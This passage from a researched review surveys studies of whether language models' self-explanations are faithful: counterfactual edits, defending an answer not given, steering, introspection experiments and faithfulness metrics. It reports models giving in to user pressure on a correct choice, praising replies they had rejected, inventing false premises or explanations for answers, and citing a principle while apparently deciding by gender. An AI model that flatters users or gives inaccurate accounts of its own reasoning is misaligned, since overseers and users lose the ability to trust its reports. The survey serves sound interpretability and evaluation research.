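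### Whether larger models do better

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested ten open models on film reviews and entailment questions, and asked for minimal edits. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the flip rate, which is the share of edits that changed the model's answer. These are the flip rates for seven of the models with the plainest request:

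| Model | Film reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points, but most of the gain occurs among the small models. On film reviews, Llama gained only 2.5 points over about three doublings, from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest model whose size Mayne and colleagues give has 27 billion parameters, so they may have started in the range where added size helps less. They also compared models from five developers, whose training differs in many ways besides scale. Kalyvas and colleagues isolated size better by comparing models within the same family.

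The two studies also define a small edit differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, and they caution that preserving most of the text does not make an edit the smallest possible one. Changing "dull" to "engaging" alters only one word but may move a review far past the decision boundary, whereas increasing a house's size from 3,000 to 3,500 square feet is a small change by any measure. This probably explains why models asked for minimal edits flipped most film reviews but few house prices.

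In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results for the plain request, the larger model of each family produced valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of 18 comparisons, with one tie. They nevertheless write that smaller models tend to do so more often, which seems to add a third view. Taken together, these results suggest that larger models are better at writing an edit that flips their answer, at least up to a point, but they don't show that larger models can locate their decision boundaries.

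Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking for a rationale first, so that the model listed the words behind its answer and then edited only those. The edits looked more human, as the average share of changes falling on words that people had marked as evidence rose from 40% to 46%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the edits also became less faithful, but the average flip rates only partly support this. The rate was 63% with a rationale first, 65% when the model edited with its original answer still in view, and 62% with the plain request. Better evidence comes from the three largest Qwen models, whose flip rates fell on both tasks when they had to give a rationale first.

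### What a distant counterfactual shows

When o3 turns a modest house into the largest one in the dataset, the edit shows that it can describe an expensive house. Almost any model or person could have proposed the same edit. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model can pass their test without self-knowledge. If it imitates people well in both classifying and editing, its classifications will agree with its edits.

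In the toy classifier, the biography (2, 1, 1) gets the label "dentist", and the nearest tie with surgeon is (2, 0.6, 1.2). A language model might instead propose (2, 0, 10), a biography of someone with long experience that never mentions teeth. The edit is valid because surgeon would score 16 and dentist 6. But it shows only that the classifier associates surgeons with experience and dentists with teeth, not that dentist originally scored just 1 point higher than surgeon.

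A distant counterfactual can also conceal the reason for a decision. According to Madsen and colleagues, Amazon discovered in 2018 that membership of a women's chess club counted against job candidates, while membership of a chess club counted in their favour. Deleting the word "women's" would have exposed this. Giving the same candidate a better degree and ten more years of experience might also have changed the recommendation, but without revealing the effect of that word.

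An invalid edit is more dangerous if nobody checks it. The clinician's patient might work to lower his blood pressure to 110 when the model would still have rated him at high risk. If somebody runs the model on the edit, even a failure is informative, because it shows that this change alone isn't enough to alter the prediction.

Even a valid edit right next to the decision boundary describes only one point. *Explanation cards* are one proposed way to keep people from reading too much into such points. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Working more hours flips the bank's decision, but increasing the hours further flips it back. Someone who treated the counterfactual as a minimum could work too many hours and lose the favorable decision.

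### Training and newer models

Self-written counterfactuals can improve with training. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used 50,000 one-word edits to train two models based on Llama 2. To make each edit, they masked each word of a text in turn to find the one that most supported the model's answer, then replaced it with a word that suited the runner-up class. For the larger model, the flip rate rose from 30.3% to 59.5% on a sentiment task and from 4.9% to 41.7% on news topics, but fell from 24.3% to 19.2% on entailment. Training on the tasks' correct labels instead of the edits lowered the flip rate in five of six cases.

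So the low flip rates of untrained models are not a fixed limit. But the training may have taught a general habit rather than self-knowledge. For example, replacing the most emotive word with its opposite would flip almost any sentiment classifier's prediction. Trying the edits on a different model would help to distinguish the two. If they flipped that model's predictions just as often, the habit would be the simpler explanation.

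The evidence on boundaries is also getting old. The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested date from April 2025, and Kalyvas and colleagues used open models from 2024. Whether the frontier models of 2026 can find their own boundaries is an open question.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on 18 models, including somewhat newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model explained its answers in ordinary prose, and other language models used the explanations to predict its answers to similar cases. The explanations cut the rate of wrong predictions by 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. Larger Qwen 3 models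 gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

This is compatible with the failures on house prices, because a model may be able to report that area matters a great deal to its answer without being able to identify the area, say 4,500 square feet, at which its answer changes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) likewise found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers, but the size of the effect varied with how the researchers constructed the altered questions.

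## Asking a language model to defend an answer it did not give

An investigator can check a self-written counterfactual by running the model on it. A defence in ordinary prose has no such built-in check, but it is what people most often ask for. Suppose a language model has labelled a biography "dentist" and the investigator wants to hear about "surgeon". There are three common ways to ask:

- **"Argue for surgeon."** This request makes no claim about the past. A model that had never classified the biography could answer it equally well.
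- **"Why did you not say surgeon?"** This question assumes that something counted against surgeon when the model answered. The model can report what that was, if it has any access to it, or reread the biography and think of an objection.
- **"You said surgeon. Why?"** This is false, so the right reply is a correction. If the model explains the choice instead, its reasons cannot be what caused the choice, because it never made one.

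The false statement is therefore the most useful test of the three, because the investigator knows in advance that any reasons the model gives for its "choice" are invented.

### How the question changes the reply

A language model generates each token from everything in its context, which now includes the biography, the answer "dentist" and the new question. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the text so far determines the model's internal state, the state determines a score for every possible next token, and a selection rule picks one. Adding a question changes the text and so the state, which means the defence of "surgeon" comes from a different state than "dentist" did. Mentioning surgeons can make words about surgery more likely, even if the model had never come close to answering "surgeon".

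In a standard transformer, however, new text doesn't change what the network computed for earlier tokens, and later tokens can use those computations through attention. A defence could therefore come from rereading the biography, reading reasons the model wrote earlier, or retrieving something it computed before it answered, and all three can produce the same text.

A model's own answer also affects what it says next. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it revise its choice. They either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx", and in most conditions added advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the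 first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. An investigator who asks a model to defend "surgeon" while its answer "dentist" is still visible may therefore get a weaker case than one who asks in a new conversation.

An explanation written after a choice cannot have caused it, but asking for the reasons first has a different drawback, because it may change the choice. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters answer a housing survey as fictional residents. When the models had to explain themselves before choosing, their choices differed from those they made without explaining in 20.6% to 35.3% of comparisons. Each answer was an independent sample, so some of this disagreement is probably chance.

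### Choice blindness in people

People also defend their choices with reasons that did not produce them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and they instead described nonexistent differences between the stockings.

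In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped their choice for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the rest, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect known as choice blindness. People notice more when they already have opinions on the subject. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, they noticed between a third and half of the reversals of their answers.

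Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot replies. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the reply they had rejected. Participants detected 9% of these swaps. One participant chose a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

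Some of the other justifications matched the reply the person had originally picked, even though the person did not report a swap. So someone who fails to notice a swap may still keep some trace of their original reason.

### Telling models that they chose the other response

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model picked the better of two chatbot replies and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model, in a calm tone, that it had preferred the other reply, and asked what made that one stronger. The test used 200 pairs of replies and included a control in which the same wording named the model's actual choice.

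Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot example, DeepSeek-V3 rejected one reply as unhelpful and repetitive. When falsely told that it had preferred that reply, it praised it as focused and clear.

The nine models could still read their original choice and reasons in the conversation, so their success may not reflect self-knowledge. Wu therefore repeated the test with only a bare choice, such as "B", in the model's first message. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The letter alone was enough to reveal the mistake, so the model must have relied on its written reasons to notice or resist it. If it had remembered a reason, deleting the written ones should have mattered less.

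Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six continued to detect the false statement almost perfectly. Wu suggests that these six reread the original replies. They may have only compared the letter in their first message with the letter in the question. Either method would let them correct the investigator without retaining any information about why they chose "B".

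Models may also accept a false statement to go along with the user. In another condition, Wu described each model's choice correctly but called the other reply much better and urged the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% among the thirteen models for which this condition ran as planned. Models that had reliably corrected the calmly stated mistake gave in under this pressure, so a model may defend the foil even if it can identify its original answer.

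Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their initial preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak when it disagreed with the human annotators' choice, which is little evidence of how close the model's own scores were. Comparing the probabilities of the two letters would better test whether close runners-up are the easiest foils to get a model to defend.

### Steering a model to the other answer

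Wu changed what the text said about a model's choice, whereas Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, changed the model's internal activity so that it actually gave the other answer, and then examined its reasons. They tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions that involved spotting anachronisms, checking logical deductions, judging whether actions were socially acceptable and deciding whether sentences about sport were plausible.

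1. They let a model reason through 500 questions and recorded its activity just before the reasoning began.
2. They averaged this activity over the questions it went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction *w*.
3. They used *w* to predict the model's answers to 500 new questions before it had written any reasoning.
4. They took questions the model had answered correctly and ran them again, adding a multiple of *w* to its activity at every new token to push it towards the wrong answer.
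5. When the answer flipped, they had GPT-5-mini check whether the written premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them.

If *x* is the model's activity at one layer, the push in step 4 is

steered activity = *x* + α × *w*

where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

The table shows how well the early activity predicted the answer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also shows how often models changed a correct answer when Cox and colleagues deleted the reasoning or replaced it with misleading reasoning. Each range covers the five models.

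| Task | Prediction from activity before the reasoning | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The answers to questions about anachronisms and social acceptability were almost fully predictable before the model wrote any reasoning, but misleading reasoning still overturned most answers about anachronisms. Prediction was worst for logical deduction, where written reasoning helped accuracy most. Cox and colleagues think *w* probably represents a general concept such as "implausible", which determines the answer in context, rather than a stored "yes" or "no".

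Pushing along *w* flipped answers more often than pushing equally hard in a random direction perpendicular to *w*. The random push also flipped some answers, approaching half at high strengths, as would happen if the model were guessing. When asked about the footballer Lionel Messi, a steered model supported its new answer by falsely stating that he was a basketball player.

Such neat rationalisations were in the minority. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning as follows:

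| Premises | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false | 47 | 108 |

The judge gave the same classification to 81.5% of the sample when it repeated the exercise. The proportions also depend on the strength of the push, because stronger pushes produced incoherent reasoning more often. But the 47 cases with false premises and a valid conclusion show that a defence of the foil can be logically coherent and still be made up, so an investigator who checked only the logic would have missed them.

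In the 40 cases with true premises and a wrong conclusion, the written reasons did not support the new answer, so they probably did not produce it. Cox and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, and they acknowledge that this may have directly favoured one answer word over the other. Stopping the push just before the answer would show whether the push had changed the answer through the reasoning.

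The result may not extend to models trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues tried the same method on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, and steering had a negligible effect on its answers. This was true even for anachronisms, where the early activity still predicted the answer well. They speculate that such models depend more on the reasoning they write.

### Reasons that did not exist before the question

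Steering experiments show that a model can invent reasons for an answer that someone else caused. In a September 2026 preprint, Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, tested whether a model might also report a choice that did not exist until someone asked about it. He gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked what they had chosen.

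Every run had the same text up to that question, and therefore the same internal state, yet the answers were spread across the ten options. The runs could not have contained different secret choices, because they were identical until the model selected its final answer. When Shkolnikov instead wrote a particular choice into the conversation and labelled it secret, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep to a secret choice when there was one.

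He uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice or reason as evidence that it existed earlier. Explanations followed the same pattern as choices. Once random sampling had picked an option and the model could see it, the model's explanation supported that option. When he supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model gave that reason.

The secret-choice game is an extreme case, because nothing in the prompt favours any option. A biography that mentions root canals does favour "dentist", and work by Cox and colleagues suggests that a model can already have an answer before it writes any reasons. Shkolnikov's result therefore does not show that every defence is invented after the fact, only that we cannot tell from the defence alone whether it was.

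The argument also applies to ordinary answers if the model picks them at random in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a language model gives "dentist" a probability of 0.731 and "surgeon" 0.269, as the toy classifier did. Over many runs from the same state, it will answer "surgeon" about 27% of the time. The root canals explain why "dentist" was more likely, but only the random draw explains why one run produced "dentist" and another produced "surgeon". A model that defends whichever answer it is given will still offer a reason for either one.

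### Asking whether an answer was intended

The best evidence that models have some access to their earlier states comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic announced the work in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the details. One experiment used a prefill, text that someone else writes into the model's side of the conversation. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident.

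Claude models typically called the reply "bread" an accident. They could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" was an odd reply, so this result alone is no better evidence of memory than Wu's. Lindsey therefore kept the text the same but added a pattern associated with "bread" to Claude's internal activity while it processed the sentence, before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often.

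Lindsey tested 50 combinations of sentence and word, with two controls. One control used the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the match with the reply mattered. In the other, the right pattern was injected after the reply, while Claude was reading the question about it, which did not have a similar effect. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so Claude's answer must have depended partly on its activity before the reply. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one.

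However, when Claude accepted "bread" as intended, it also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. The injection influenced its judgement of whether it had meant the word, but Claude did not identify the injection as the cause. Someone who asks why a model did not say "surgeon" wants to know the cause, so an invented explanation like this would not answer the question.

Related experiments found the same gap between noticing something and explaining it. Lindsey also told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept only about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms on this kind of test. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald,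 2026) found that large open models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably identify it, and that they tended to make up common, concrete concepts instead.

It is also unclear when a model recognises that a reply was not its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants are more certain about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. This difference in certainty could serve as an automatic signal that a reply is foreign. But when asked directly whether its reply was prefilled, a model uses a different mechanism, which operates only just before it makes the assessment. So instead of keeping a running record of whether they wrote the text, models may work it out when asked. That is compatible with Lindsey's result, because a model can consult its earlier activity while working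 out an answer.

Detection is still unreliable in Claude Opus 4.5, a somewhat newer model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that the model detected 9% to 35% of prefills that opposed its usual preferences on low-stakes questions, with no false alarms.

Researchers could adapt Lindsey's method to foils by injecting a pattern for "surgeon" before a model answers "dentist", then asking whether it had seriously considered another occupation and, if so, which one. If the model named surgeon more often after this injection than after one for "accountant", with the visible text unchanged, its report would depend on an internal state that existed before the question.

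### Using a defence as a list of things to test

A defence of the foil can be useful even if it does not report how the model reached its original answer. A language model asked to argue for "surgeon" will probably list several supporting details, some of which an investigator might have missed. "Argue for surgeon" is the best wording because it does not invite the model to make claims about its earlier reasoning. Asking in a new conversation also prevents the model from seeing its earlier answer, "dentist", and being influenced by it.

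The investigator can then test each detail:

1. Check that the biography contains it, because models can misreport a text, as Rastogi's did when they wrongly described facts as missing.
2. Remove the detail, leave everything else alone, and run the model again in a new conversation.
3. Compare the scores of both answers before and after, if they are available. The output may stay the same even though the margin has changed.

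Suppose a language model defends "surgeon" for the toy classifier's biography by citing the medical workplace and the years of experience. Removing the experience raises dentist's margin to 2, but removing the workplace leaves it at 1, even though both sound like good reasons.

As with self-written counterfactuals, comparing the list with another model's would help show whether the original model has any special information about itself. Even if it doesn't, its list would be an easy source of ideas.

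The list is least likely to include factors that nobody would offer as a good reason. If the model gives "surgeon" a lower score whenever a biography uses "she", a defence of "surgeon" based on the person's qualifications need not mention the pronoun. The investigator has to add the pronoun to the list and test it too.

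## How the faithfulness of these explanations is tested

Deleting a detail and running the model again tests a single claim. To judge a whole explanation or compare explanation methods, researchers combine the results of many reruns into a score. An uninformative explanation can do well on most of these scores.

### Deleting and keeping parts of the input

Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for explanations that pick out the important words of a text. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them, *s*(*x*) is the probability of the class the model gave and *R* is the set of selected words:

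comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model depended on the selected words. A lower sufficiency score is better, because it means those words support the class almost as well as the full text does.

The results depend on which score *s* stands for. This table gives both measures for each feature of the dentist's biography in the toy classifier, then shows how deleting the feature changes the dentist class's logit and margins.

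| Selected feature | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Drop in dentist's logit | Drop in margin over surgeon | Drop in margin over accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical workplace | 0.154 | 0.231 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Dental terms | 0.462 | −0.056 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Years of experience | −0.150 | 0.575 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Measured by probability, the dental terms are the best explanation of "dentist". Measured by the logit, the workplace is. Neither column answers "why dentist rather than surgeon?", since both measure only the fact's score. For a fact and a foil, the natural replacement for *s* is the margin, *m*(*x*) = logit of the fact − logit of the foil:

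contrastive comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *R*)

contrastive sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*R* alone)

Deleting features that favour the fact should shrink its margin over the foil, and deleting features that favour the foil should widen it. The two groups need separate tests because their effects offset each other. Deleting the dental terms and the years of experience together reduces dentist's margin over surgeon by only 1, less than deleting the dental terms alone.

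Some tests check the size of each effect as well as its direction. Infidelity, another score that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, compares the change an attribution predicts with the change that occurs. If φ gives the predicted effect of one unit of each feature, and *I* is a random change subtracted from the input, then

infidelity = average of (φ · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

The attribution (0, 0, 1) for "accountant" gets a perfect score of zero when *s* is the accountant logit, although the toy classifier would never output "accountant". An explanation can therefore describe a foil's logit perfectly without concerning any decision the model could have made.

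Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. With all three features deleted, the toy classifier gives each occupation a probability of one third. The probability of surgeon, the foil, rises from 0.269, so deleting the whole biography appears to reveal support for it. Blurring bird photographs similarly raised the runner-up's share, whichever regions the ordinary heat map had marked. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen features provides a baseline that shows how much of the rise comes from deletion itself.

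Another remedy, called ROAR, retrains the model on inputs with the supposedly important parts masked. The masked inputs then resemble the training data, but the retrained model is different from the one that needed explaining.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use only real inputs. If a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra, they measure the share of other photographs with zebras that get the same label. They call this share sufficiency, a name DeYoung uses for a different measure. A contrastive version would take biographies that mention root canals and count how often dentist outscores surgeon. In the toy classifier, dentist would not always outscore surgeon, because a years score of 3 outweighs a single dental term.

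The result of a faithfulness test depends on which inputs the investigator samples. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They also prove that nobody can verify this kind of faithfulness from samples unless explanations recur across inputs. This is a serious limitation for free-text explanations, because almost every one is unique.

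### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Prose explanations seldom correspond to a set of words that a researcher could delete. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, add words instead:

1. Record the model's answer to an input.
2. Insert a word or short phrase, trying several positions and candidates, until the answer changes.
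3. Read the model's explanation of its new answer.
4. Count the explanation as unfaithful if it mentions none of the inserted words.

In one case, a model compared a description of a musician in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit" and judged the relation neutral. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to contradiction, which is reasonable because the musician's suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

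The test suits contrastive questions well because the researchers know which word in the edit changed the prediction from "neutral" (the foil) to "contradiction" (the fact). They could ask the model why it no longer predicts "neutral" and check whether the explanation mentions "blue".

Atanasova and colleagues trained four kinds of explaining model, all based on the small T5-base, and inserted both random words and words chosen by a second trained model into the inputs. In the worst case for each task, they found an insertion that changed the prediction but that the explanation didn't mention for 37% of sentence pairs, 52% of questions about which of two sentences defies common sense, and 59% of multiple-choice questions. The researchers tried only four positions with four candidates each, and a longer search would probably have found more, so these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness.

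They also acknowledge that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to other words in the text. An explanation that cited only those other words would fail the test even though it was partly right. They expect such cases to be rare but did not check.

A second test in the same paper builds a new input from the reasons in an explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. One model answered "neutral" when asked whether people standing outside a building were "having a chat before going into the work building", and explained that talking does not mean having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second follows from the first. This contradicts the stated reason but does not reveal the real one. On the common-sense task, 23% to 40% of explanations failed the test, but it works only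 where explanations follow predictable patterns.

### Correlating mentions with effects

A model can pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole input in its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, prove that this loophole lets a model get a perfect score without giving any information about which words mattered. Siegel and others had earlier proposed a correlational test that also includes insertions with little or no effect:

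CCT = correlation between (explanation mentions the word: 1 or 0) and (size of the change in class probabilities)

phi-CCT = correlation between (explanation mentions the word: 1 or 0) and (answer changes: 1 or 0)

The 2025 paper introduces phi-CCT, a simpler test that needs only the model's text, so researchers can use it on commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT across models and prompts, compared with 9% for the original insertion test.

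Suppose researchers insert 100 words and 10 of them change the answer. Three models explain themselves as follows:

| Style of explanation | Decisive words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Insertion test | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 80% | 0.41 |
| Concise | 4 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 40% | 0.48 |
| Repeats the whole input | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | No correlation |

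The correlation detects the model that repeats everything. But it also ranks the concise model above the detailed one, although the concise model leaves out most of the words that decided its answers. Few of the inserted words were decisive, so the detailed model's 18 unnecessary mentions lower its score considerably. If half the insertions had been decisive and each model had mentioned the same proportions of decisive and other words, the detailed model would have scored 0.60 and the concise one 0.46. The ranking can therefore depend on which words the researchers insert.

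Siegel and colleagues met this problem in a task where only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, and asking for concise explanations appeared to make the model more faithful. To address it, they developed a metric called F-AUROC. They prompt a model for explanations of five lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, they plot the share of decisive words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, then measure the area under the line joining the outermost points. A score of 0.5 means the mentions carry no information about which words were decisive, and 1 is a perfect score. If a single model produced both the detailed and the concise explanations in the table, it would score 0.83 based on those two points, however rare decisive words were.

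### Whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully

Siegel and colleagues ran these tests on 75 models from 13 families. The open models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they used another model to select the most natural 5% of the candidate insertions, then tested 20,000 of those. Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the measures also rose with a model's accuracy on the tasks, and F-AUROC tracked accuracy most closely.

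The tasks may explain much of this, because they require common sense and the words that change an accurate model's answer are often ones a sensible person would mention anyway. When the researchers inserted "exultantly" into a sentence about a teacher's class enjoying a field trip, Qwen 2.5 72B changed its answer from neutral to contradiction and cited the word, as most people would.

Sometimes the word that changes a prediction is not a sensible reason for it. The same model was almost certain that a description of a man sweeping the ground left open whether he was outdoors. Adding "greyish" before "building" in the description made it 94% confident that he was. Its explanation was that sweeping implies being outdoors, which applied equally before the change. Siegel and colleagues caution that their results concern tasks where an accurate model probably has no conflict between a plausible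 explanation and a faithful one. The trend with size is therefore weak evidence about factors that a model would not cite as good reasons.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability tests ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. An explanation need not mention any particular word to pass. Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For each record, they found real records that differed in at most two features. Five language models then predicted how the model under test would classify those neighbours, first knowing only its original answer and then with its explanation as well. The score is the share of mistakes that the explanation removes:

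normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. All 18 models had positive gains, but accuracy itself rose by only 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

The questions had only two possible answers, so predicting whether the model would change its answer meant predicting whether it would give the foil. With more classes, an observer could correctly predict that the model would stop answering "dentist" without knowing whether it would choose "surgeon". A contrastive version of the test should therefore have observers predict which of the two answers the model scores higher.

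In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle cannot account for both choices, and gender is the most likely explanation. But each model answered each question only once, so ruling out chance in any single case would require repeated runs.

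Random variation in the models' answers explains less than half of the remaining failures. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the best score a perfect observer could achieve given how much the models' answers varied. For Qwen 3 32B, this maximum was 78% and the actual gain was 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%.

The gain also depends on the observer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth gave the same explanations to a weaker and a stronger language model. Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 32 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 16. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 30 and 15 points. The stronger model had less to gain because it could already predict more answers without help. Each observer also had to decide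 whether it could infer an answer, so part of the improvement may come from guessing more often.

The results also depend on how researchers alter the questions. Hong and Roth replaced key terms with related ones, changed quantity words such as "all" to "some", added background facts or reversed an assumption. Replacing terms produced the largest gains for the weaker observer in four of six settings, while changing quantity words produced some of the largest gains for the stronger one. No type of question was best throughout, so a high gain on one type may not carry over to another.

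Observers can also do well by repeating the model's original answer, since small changes to the input often leave it the same. Hong and Roth measure this habit, called anchoring, by counting how often an observer predicts the original answer again. An investigator who wants to know what would have produced the foil would learn more from observers' accuracy on inputs where the model did switch to it.

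### Rewriting the explanation

Another family of tests changes the explanation and leaves the question alone. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, adapted one such test from the work of Madsen and colleagues on self-written counterfactuals:

1. Have the model answer a question and explain its answer.
2. Edit the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer.
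3. In a new conversation, give the model the original question together with the edited explanation.
4. Count the original explanation as faithful if the model now gives the different answer.

Step 3 tests only how the model responds to an explanation in its input. The original explanation did not exist when the model first answered, so it cannot have caused that answer. Suppose a model chose "dentist" because of a pronoun, then generated an explanation citing root canals. If an edited explanation citing hip operations changes the answer to "surgeon", the original explanation passes, although it never mentioned the pronoun. If the model's answers are easily swayed by its input, almost any explanation will pass. The test can also fail an accurate explanation, because some models keep giving the right answer despite bad arguments.

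A text can change a model's answer even when the model didn't need the text to produce that answer. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, misleading reasoning changed most answers about anachronisms, although those answers could be predicted before the model wrote any reasoning.

A suitable control repeats the test with an explanation written by someone else and edited in the same way. If the model follows that explanation just as often, the score measures how susceptible the model is to arguments. Dhaini and colleagues ran a related check while studying explanations as examples in prompts. When they attached each explanation to a different question from the same dataset, accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points lower on average than with matching explanations that had scored well for faithfulness. On a sarcasm task, however, mismatched self-explanations raised accuracy by 6 points. The models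 clearly used some of what the explanations said, but part of the explanations' influence did not depend on their being matched to the right question.

### Training a model to pass

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used the insertion test to train models. They inserted random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and recorded which ones changed a model's answer. The model then received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would be right only half the time.

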